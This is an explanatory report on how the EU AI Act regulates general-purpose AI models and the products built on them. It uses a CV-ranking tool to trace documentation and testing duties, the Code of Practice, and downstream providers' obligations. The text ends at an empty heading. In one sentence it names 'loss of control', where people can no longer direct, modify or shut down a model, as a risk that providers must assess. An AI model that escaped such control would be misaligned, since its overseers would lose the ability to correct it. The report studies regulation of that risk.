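# General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act and the assurance of models used in many systems

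## General-purpose models, the systems built on them, and the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, in which a company must make sure a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and the requirements grow with the harm the product could do. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which are further up the supply chain.

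The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. Researchers have used the older term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also uses a rough indicator based on whether training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and whether the model can generate language, images or video. The indicator is not decisive, since a model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

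### From the developer to the job applicant

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, a network that produces text, and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Offering the model in the EU places it on the market and makes the developer a model provider. The same applies to models offered through software libraries, downloads or physical copies, which are listed alongside APIs in *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

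A software company buys access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool that ranks CVs. It writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to job descriptions and applicants' files, adds a screen for recruiters, and sells the result under its own name. This company is a downstream provider because it supplies an AI system that contains someone else's model. It did not train the model and cannot inspect it. The term also covers a developer that builds a product on its own model, and that developer has the duties for both the model and the system.

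An employer buys the tool and uses it to draw up shortlists. The Act calls the employer a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The last person in the chain is the applicant, whose CV the tool ranks and who has no contract with any of these companies.

Supervision is divided in the same way. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises model providers, while national authorities supervise most of the systems. Where one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office also supervises the system, with some exceptions, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus.

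According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) run on models from a small number of suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. A flaw in one popular model can therefore appear in many products at once. The Act calls the gravest form of this problem systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread along the whole supply chain. Providers of those models have extra duties under the Act.

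### Where the model ends and the system begins

Under Recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system by itself. It needs further components to become one, "such as for example a user interface". However, Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

The gap also exists outside the EU. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and searched regulations, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, and 43 of a model. They also traced how the meaning of "model" changed in documents from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system the Act largely follows. In 2019 the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, and by 2024 as the core component that turns inputs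 into outputs. The newer description fits a language model much better, because it is hard to name anything that a language model represents.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler test. The model consists of the trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture, the specification of how a computer calculates with them. Everything else belongs to the system. Applied to the CV tool, their test gives these answers:

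| Component | Its job in the CV tool | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters that the developer fixed in training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained parameters that adjusts the model to recruitment | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on how to rank applicants | No |
| Retrieval database | Job descriptions that the software looks up and adds to the model's input | No |
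| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of words | No |
| Output filter | A check that blocks certain answers | Unclear |

The test does not settle whether a filter belongs to the model or the system. Sun and colleagues allow in their component-by-component analysis that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of a model, but they place output filters on the system side when they discuss EU law. They also leave open whether the tools an agent uses are part of the system.

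Commercial practice makes it harder still to distinguish models from systems. Providers often sell a model bundled with safety filters and a system prompt, and call the whole bundle a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document covers product-level safety filters. If a developer tests a model with its own filter and prompt, and a software company then replaces both, the test result is for a different system from the one the software company sells.

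A criminal case in China depended on these added parts. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and they argued that the ability to write explicit text came with the model. The court examined the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design that they had added or changed, and concluded that these choices had drawn out the explicit content. The case arose under Chinese criminal law and is no guide to liability in the EU, but it illustrates that a model may pass rigorous safety assessments and still behave differently once a company has put it inside a system. Sun and colleagues make the same technical point, though they argue for it rather than measure it.

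### Why a model without a purpose did not fit

The Act sorts AI systems by what they are for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as the page's example of "CV-sorting software for recruitment", come second and must meet detailed requirements. The third level includes chatbots, whose providers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems carry no specific obligations. The Commission still quotes an estimate from the time of the original proposal that put their share at 85%.

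A system's risk level depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model can therefore be used in both a high-risk hiring tool and a customer-service chatbot that requires little more than a notice to the user.

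Many of the rules for high-risk systems depend on that declared purpose. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes this assessment as fixing a baseline, made up of the intended purpose and the conditions for working properly, against which the system is later monitored. Article 3 defines "performance" as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose, so a general-purpose model by itself has no performance in this sense. It has test scores, but somebody still has to work out what they mean for a particular purpose, such as hiring.

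*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specific purpose, without which general-purpose AI cannot be assigned to a risk category. Lawmakers could have waited until a company gave the model a purpose and regulated only that company, but the company may be unable to fix problems introduced earlier. If the training data left the model worse at judging text by non-native speakers, for example, the CV tool will have the same weakness, and its maker may never learn the cause.

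### How the Act got a chapter on models

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 dealt with systems and their uses. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that general-purpose models were absent from the proposal and were added later at the urging of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council acted first, with a position of 6 December 2022 that covered general-purpose AI systems but did not apply the high-risk rules to them directly. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), a later implementing act was to specify how those rules should apply, after a detailed impact assessment.

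OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and a question that had looked technical became one of the most contested in the legislation. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of the new models. It defined foundation models separately and addressed the entire supply chain, with the aim of dealing with problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position in the autumn negotiations. The two sides reached agreement in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

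The compromise dropped the term "foundation model", as the law firm CMS points out, and replaced it with "general-purpose AI model" and "general-purpose AI system". The system is a product, such as an all-round chat assistant, that contains a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers only the models. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes this as a different regulatory approach from the rest of the Act, where the rules depend on a system's risk level. General-purpose systems still fall under those risk-based rules. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May.

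The Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus has since moved some of them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, including through fines |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to listed uses such as hiring |
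| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to AI safety components of regulated products such as medical devices |

Under the original schedule, the rules for hiring tools would have started on 2 August 2026, the same day as enforcement against model providers. Legislators postponed the rules for hiring tools, largely because the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing conformity were behind schedule. This leaves sixteen months in which the Commission can fine the model provider but the maker of the CV tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. During that period, assurance depends more on the model provider's own testing and documentation than the Act was designed for.

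### What "trustworthy" means, and what a test can show

The Act's stated aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had already advised the Commission, in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group set out seven requirements, covering human control, safety and reliability, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

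For the CV tool these are fairly concrete. A recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking. The tool should give accurate and reproducible results, have a fallback if it fails, and keep applicants' files private. Applicants should know that software took part in the decision. The tool should not mark people down for their sex or a disability. Its makers should consider its effects on society and the environment, and somebody must answer for mistakes and offer redress.

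Several of these requirements depend on people and procedures outside the model. Training a model cannot provide a recruiter with time to read the rejected CVs, or a complaints office. The expert group addressed its requirements to AI systems, and Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which restates them as non-binding principles, calls for applying them to the design and use of models "when possible". Ferrario's account of trustworthiness helps explain this qualification. On that account, a system deserves trust if it keeps a set of commitments determined by its intended function and context. A model with no settled function has no complete set to keep, although a few commitments, such as not revealing personal data from its training, would make sense in almost any product.

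To rely on any such commitment, a buyer or regulator needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that something will behave as claimed. Part of the evidence comes from tests of the model and of the system built on it. To test the claim that the CV tool treats men and women alike, the model's developer could give the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the first name and compare the answers. This is a model-level evaluation, which tests the model by itself, before anyone builds it into a particular product. The software company could repeat the comparison on the finished tool, with its own prompt, database and filter, on real vacancies and with recruiters using it. This is a system-level evaluation, which tests the finished product in the conditions of its use. Transfer is the degree to which the result for the model holds for the system. If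 the model ranks the paired CVs equally and the tool does not, the result has failed to transfer.

Most existing work focuses on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, cites a 2025 finding that more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. Starting with the model is practical because one test could in principle inform every company downstream. But the developer runs that test before those companies have written their prompts, chosen their data or found customers, so it is unclear what the test can establish about products that do not yet exist.

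## What the Act requires of those who supply the model

The EU AI Act sets out, in two tiers of duties, what a developer must test, record and pass on to the companies that build on its model. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus left both lists of duties unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

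### The duties of every model provider

Article 53 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The authorities receive this only if they ask for it. The provider must also give a second set of information to companies that intend to build the model into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, it must provide this information without waiting for a request. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

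The copyright policy is mainly about opt-outs. EU law broadly allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and model providers must be able to recognise and respect such reservations. According to a summary by the law firm Kennedys, *Transparency, copyright, security*, companies that sign the Code of Practice, the voluntary 2025 code for model providers, must also address infringing uses in their acceptable use policy and name a contact for complaints. The public summary of training content follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which includes copyright owners and people with other legal rights at stake among the intended beneficiaries. The maker of the CV tool would learn little from either the copyright policy or the public summary about how the model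 judges a CV.

Before offering a model in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Providers of free and open-source models have fewer duties. They need not supply either set of documentation or appoint a representative, as long as the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission adds that the provider must not charge for any of this. The copyright policy and public summary remain compulsory, and the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. Openness provides only part of the transparency that is meant to justify the exception.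 The software company can use the weights to run any test on the model, but it cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran or what went wrong.

A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company that built its product on such a model may not yet have a right to the documentation.

### What the authorities get and what the builder gets

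Annex XI sets out the minimum content of the documentation that the authorities can request, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Annex XII does the same for the documentation that downstream providers must receive.

| Item | Annex XI: authorities | Annex XII: downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
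| Release date and distribution methods | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | No | Yes, where applicable |
| Versions of relevant software | No | Yes, where applicable |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Yes | Yes |
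| Amount and main characteristics of data, and how the provider obtained it | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases | Yes | No |
| Design choices and training methods | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy use | Yes | No |
| Evaluation strategies and results | Systemic-risk models only | No |
| Adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning | Systemic-risk models only | No |
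| How software components fit together | Systemic-risk models only | No |

Annex XII lists the information the software company needs to connect the model to its product, such as the longest text the model can accept. None of the listed items is a test result, so the company cannot learn from them whether the model treats men's and women's CVs alike.

The list in Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own obligations. The article joins this condition to the list with "and", which suggests that a provider must satisfy both. A developer that knows its model ranks Hungarian CVs unreliably could supply every item in Annex XII without disclosing this, and its customers would still lack a good understanding of the model's limitations.

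That reading fits the wording best, but it gives a downstream provider limited leverage. The Act does not define "good understanding", and the duty to inform is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. A model provider could argue that disclosing detailed test results would help its competitors. The dispute would then be about how much the downstream provider needed to know, which is harder to settle than whether a required item is missing.

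The authorities' list has a similar gap. Article 53(1)(a) requires evaluation results from every provider it covers, yet Annex XI describes them only for models with systemic risk. The provider of an ordinary model must therefore record its evaluation results, but the Act does not specify which properties to evaluate or how well. The Digital Omnibus confirms this for bias. Its new Article 4a allows model providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct biases, but in the official EU text it expressly creates no obligation to look for them.

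The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code's Transparency chapter, combines the two annexes into one set of fields. A cross beside each field shows whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form makes the duties more precise by recommending lengths for most descriptions, such as about 200 words on intended or prohibited uses and up to 300 on the kinds of system the model should or should not be built into. It also adds some useful items, including the names of any earlier models the provider made this one from, and the hardware and software needed to run it.

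The form has no field for evaluation results, though the model provider can list extra materials it chooses to make available, which may include the code it used for evaluation. Downstream providers learn how the model provider cleaned and filtered its data, but not which languages, regions or subjects the data covers. They also do not receive the description of measures against bias in the training data.

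National authorities can obtain both of these through the AI Office, especially when they are checking a high-risk system whose maker did not develop the model. An inspector of the CV tool could therefore read about bias measures that the tool's own maker had never seen. This is odd, since the maker is responsible for making the tool comply. The Code reduces the problem somewhat, because signatories commit to answering downstream providers' requests for information needed to understand the model. But a small customer may not know that a relevant test exists, and so may not know to ask about it.

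### Which models carry extra duties

A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. This is a hundred times the Commission's rough indicator for a general-purpose model. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

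A provider can challenge the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that does nothing while waiting for an answer risks breaching them.

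The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, test results, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

The Commission must also consider two criteria that concern reach, the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market. High impact is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria are the most relevant part of the annex for a model used in thousands of products, because designation may rest on either capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A very popular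 model with middling capabilities could in principle qualify. However, the Code treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential feature of any systemic risk, so it remains unclear how far popularity alone can bring a model into the upper tier.

The 10²⁵ threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and make challenges quick and reliable. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The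 May 2026 version of the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it.

Once a model is in the upper tier, Article 55 requires its provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
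- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The article contains no pass mark and does not name any particular test. Most of the practical detail comes from the Code.

### How the Code turns these duties into steps

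*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to the upper tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them.

A signatory first writes a framework for managing risk. Before releasing a model, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

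For example, a provider assessing the risk that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals would describe how such an attack might unfold, gather data on past attacks, and test the model on hacking tasks. It would estimate how likely and severe the harm is and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk was too high, it could filter certain requests or limit access to vetted users, then reassess. Under the Code, it may not proceed with the model until it finds the risk acceptable.

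The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the provider considers the risks acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A reviewer can then challenge specific reasoning, but the Code does not set a common level of acceptable risk, so two providers could accept different levels.

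#### What counts as a good evaluation

The Code requires the evaluations in a full assessment to have three qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting. This depends on, for example, using a large enough sample and keeping test questions out of the training data. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. External validity means the result can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

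The Code comes closest to addressing the problem of transfer where it deals with external validity. Providers can support external validity by recording how the test environment differs from the real world and by testing in varied environments. They must also try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skills that likely attackers would have and the tools and surrounding software that the model will have in use. To identify those tools and software, providers look at planned products and at products they know of that are built on similar models.

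The chapter applies to models and not to systems, but it takes account of how a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. The Model Report must explain the provider's assumptions about how others will build the model into products, and must be updated if those uses change materially. But these duties cover only what the provider knows. A developer that sells access to thousands of companies will know its own chat assistant well but know very little about the CV tool. The evaluations also concern systemic risks, so a test of hacking ability may meet a high standard of external validity while nobody has tested how the model treats job applicants.

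#### Outside evaluators and exemptions from them

Providers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk and give them enough access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In one of two exceptions, a provider may go without independent evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none who were suitable. The provider must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

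The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that could make the new model materially more dangerous. A model that meets these conditions does not need independent evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, its provider can also skip the regular six-monthly update of the report.

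This saves providers from repeating expensive work on a smaller version of a model they have already assessed. However, the reference model need not have gone through the Code's own process. Any model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as one if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison also covers only systemic risks, so a cheaper model could score lower on hacking and weapons knowledge, qualify as safer, and still be worse at reading CVs. Companies with many routine requests have reason to choose cheaper models, so the exemption may well cover some of the most widely used ones.

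#### After release

Signatories continue to monitor the model once it is on the market. They can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, watch public forums, or study usage records in ways that protect privacy. If they sell products built on the model, they must monitor it there too. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

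A provider that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to report it if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten if somebody died. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches can include unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool. Incident reporting is therefore one upper-tier duty that covers everyday harm, but only after the harm has happened and only if somebody traces it to the model.

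Commitment 8 of the Code also specifies who inside the company must do all this, dividing the work into four responsibilities. Risk oversight belongs to a board committee or similar body, and risk ownership to executives who run research or products. Support and monitoring go to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run the business activities that create the risk. Risk assurance, for instance by a head of internal audit, gives the board a separate view of whether the process works. The Code presumes these arrangements are sufficient, but a company may organise itself differently if it can justify doing so. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, describes this allocation as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. It offers providers a detailed checklist and draws on practice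 in other safety-critical industries.

### Which harms the Code covers

Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four specified risks. The first is that a model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack easier to carry out, or makes such an attack or accident worse. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

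For anything else, the provider draws up its own list of possible systemic risks and decides which ones qualify. The Code supplies examples to consider and a list of possible causes, and most everyday harms appear only there:

| Harm or failing | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, manipulation | The provider must assess it |
| Discrimination | An example to consider; bias is also a possible cause of systemic risk |
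| Loss of privacy | An example to consider |
| Illegal or hateful content | An example to consider |
| Invented facts | A possible cause of systemic risk |
| Unreliable performance | A possible cause of systemic risk |
| Use for a task the model is not suited to | A possible cause of systemic risk |

A harm from the lower rows becomes a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the supply chain. Biased ranking of CVs could easily meet the second and third conditions if many hiring tools used the same model. The first is harder to meet, because much weaker models can also prefer some names to others. A provider could therefore consider discrimination, conclude in good faith that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and have no further duty under the Code to test for it.

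### What following the Code is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2026 the European Commission had listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Providers that do not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission by other means that they meet them.

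Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus expressly denies codes of practice this presumption and describes them as having "limited legal effect". The Code's drafters had already said that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

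The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. Only an assessment of adequacy remains, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This still helps signatories, who know what the AI Office expects and need not design their own method from scratch. But the AI Office can find that a company followed the Code and still fell short of the Act.

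The Commission's guidelines have a similar status. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, including when a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider itself. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Code will probably need revising soon. Its chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In August 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text for signature. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently.

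### Should duties on models focus on systemic risk?

It makes sense to concentrate the heaviest duties on a few extreme risks, because some dangers exist as soon as people can use the model, whatever product surrounds it. A person who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a chat window. The model provider is in a position to assess that danger, but the maker of a CV tool is not. Everyday harms depend more on the product's purpose, its data and its users, which the downstream provider knows better.

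A full assessment also requires specialist staff, outside evaluators and weeks of testing for each risk, so no developer could do one for every error in every possible use, and the AI Office could not check the results. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to state clearly that the upper-tier duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Even for that narrower task, they supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

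The objection is that an ordinary flaw can affect many people through a shared model. If a bias against non-native speakers recurs in dozens of hiring tools, each maker sees only its own product. Only the model's developer is placed to find the common cause, but the Act does not require it to look. The Act's definition of systemic risk makes this worse because it covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities. It therefore excludes harms that weaker models also cause, even though their presence in those models is part of what makes them widespread.

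On balance, the case for a narrow focus is convincing for Article 55. Its process suits rare and severe dangers, and extending it to every form of bias or factual error would probably produce a lot of paperwork and shallow tests. But that case does not justify leaving evaluation results out of Annex XII. Article 53 already requires providers outside the open-source exception to record their evaluation results for the authorities. Giving customers a summary, including the languages and tasks covered and the known failures, would add little work and make the promised "good understanding" achievable. Providers could reasonably withhold details that would expose trade secrets or help attackers.

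Such a change might not need a new law. Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". It is arguable whether that phrase covers a gap that has existed from the start, but the Commission could also add the missing field to its own form.

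## What the Act leaves to those who build on the model

The company that makes the CV tool carries most of the legal responsibility for it. From 2 December 2027, it will have the duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the tool, keep logs, give employers instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. It must also assess the tool before selling it and monitor it afterwards. These duties cover the whole product, including a model that the company did not train and whose test results it has no clear right to see.

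### Why the CV tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically to evaluate such things as likely performance at work. A tool that ranks candidates is therefore not exempt, even if its shortlist only prepares the recruiter's decision. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout would have a better case, but its maker would still have to document why it considers the program exempt before selling it and register it in an EU database.

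The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. The lawyers Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the duties was to follow.

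Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a tool before the rules start to apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model should count as a significant change, since the model does the ranking, but the Omnibus does not settle the point. A maker could avoid a good deal of work by arguing that it does not count, or by keeping an old model in service.

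### What the maker can do alone

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, a team of academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, worked through the requirements for a very similar tool in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They assumed a system that uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions for developers. The team has not yet tested the questions in user studies, but the list shows that many of the answers depend on the supplier.

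Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, started from the supplier's side and proposed what it might hand over to help with risk management, data governance, logs, accuracy, monitoring and incident reports. He did not work through documentation, instructions or human oversight. Together with the text of the Act, these two analyses give roughly this division:

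| Duty | What the maker can do itself | What it may need from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify risks in recruitment, test the tool, add safeguards | Risks the provider has already found and what it did about them |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Check its test data and any data it used for fine-tuning | Origin, gaps and bias checks of the original training data |
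| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the tool's purpose, prompts, design and tests | An account of how the provider built and trained the model |
| Logs (Article 12) | Record CVs, prompts, scores and recruiters' changes | Logs that the model service generates |
| Instructions for employers (Article 13) | State the tool's accuracy and limits, including for particular groups | Known limitations of the model |
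| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the recruiter's screen and a way to overrule the ranking | Explanations that require access to the model's internal workings |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measure results and try to attack the finished tool | Notice of updates, known weaknesses, protection against tampering during training |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Track rankings and complaints, report incidents | News of similar incidents in other products |

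The maker depends least on the model's developer when it tests the tool. Article 9 requires the maker to test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance to suit the tool's purpose. It can run paired CVs through the finished tool without knowing how the developer trained the model. Punzi and colleagues also suggest ablation tests, which remove one item from a CV, such as the name of a university, to see how the score changes. Both methods work on a closed model that the maker can reach only through an API.

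Such tests can reveal a problem but not its cause. If the tool gives lower scores to applicants who trained abroad, the fault could be in the prompt, the job descriptions or the model. Schnurr accepts that a maker can in principle test the final system independently, but points out that information about upstream tests would help the maker trace failures.

The maker of a system built on a model cannot excuse a bias by saying that it came with the model. Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, but the maker can still hide names from the model, rewrite the prompt, warn employers, or choose a different model.

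Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that accuracy presupposes a clear standard for what is correct, and many tasks have none. For example, there is no agreed correct ranking of fifty job applicants. If the maker of a hiring tool uses recruiters' past choices as the standard, the maker will reward the tool for repeating their prejudices. No supplier can solve this problem, so the maker has to choose a standard and defend it. Article 15 requires the maker to declare the resulting accuracy in the instructions.

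### Where it depends on the supplier

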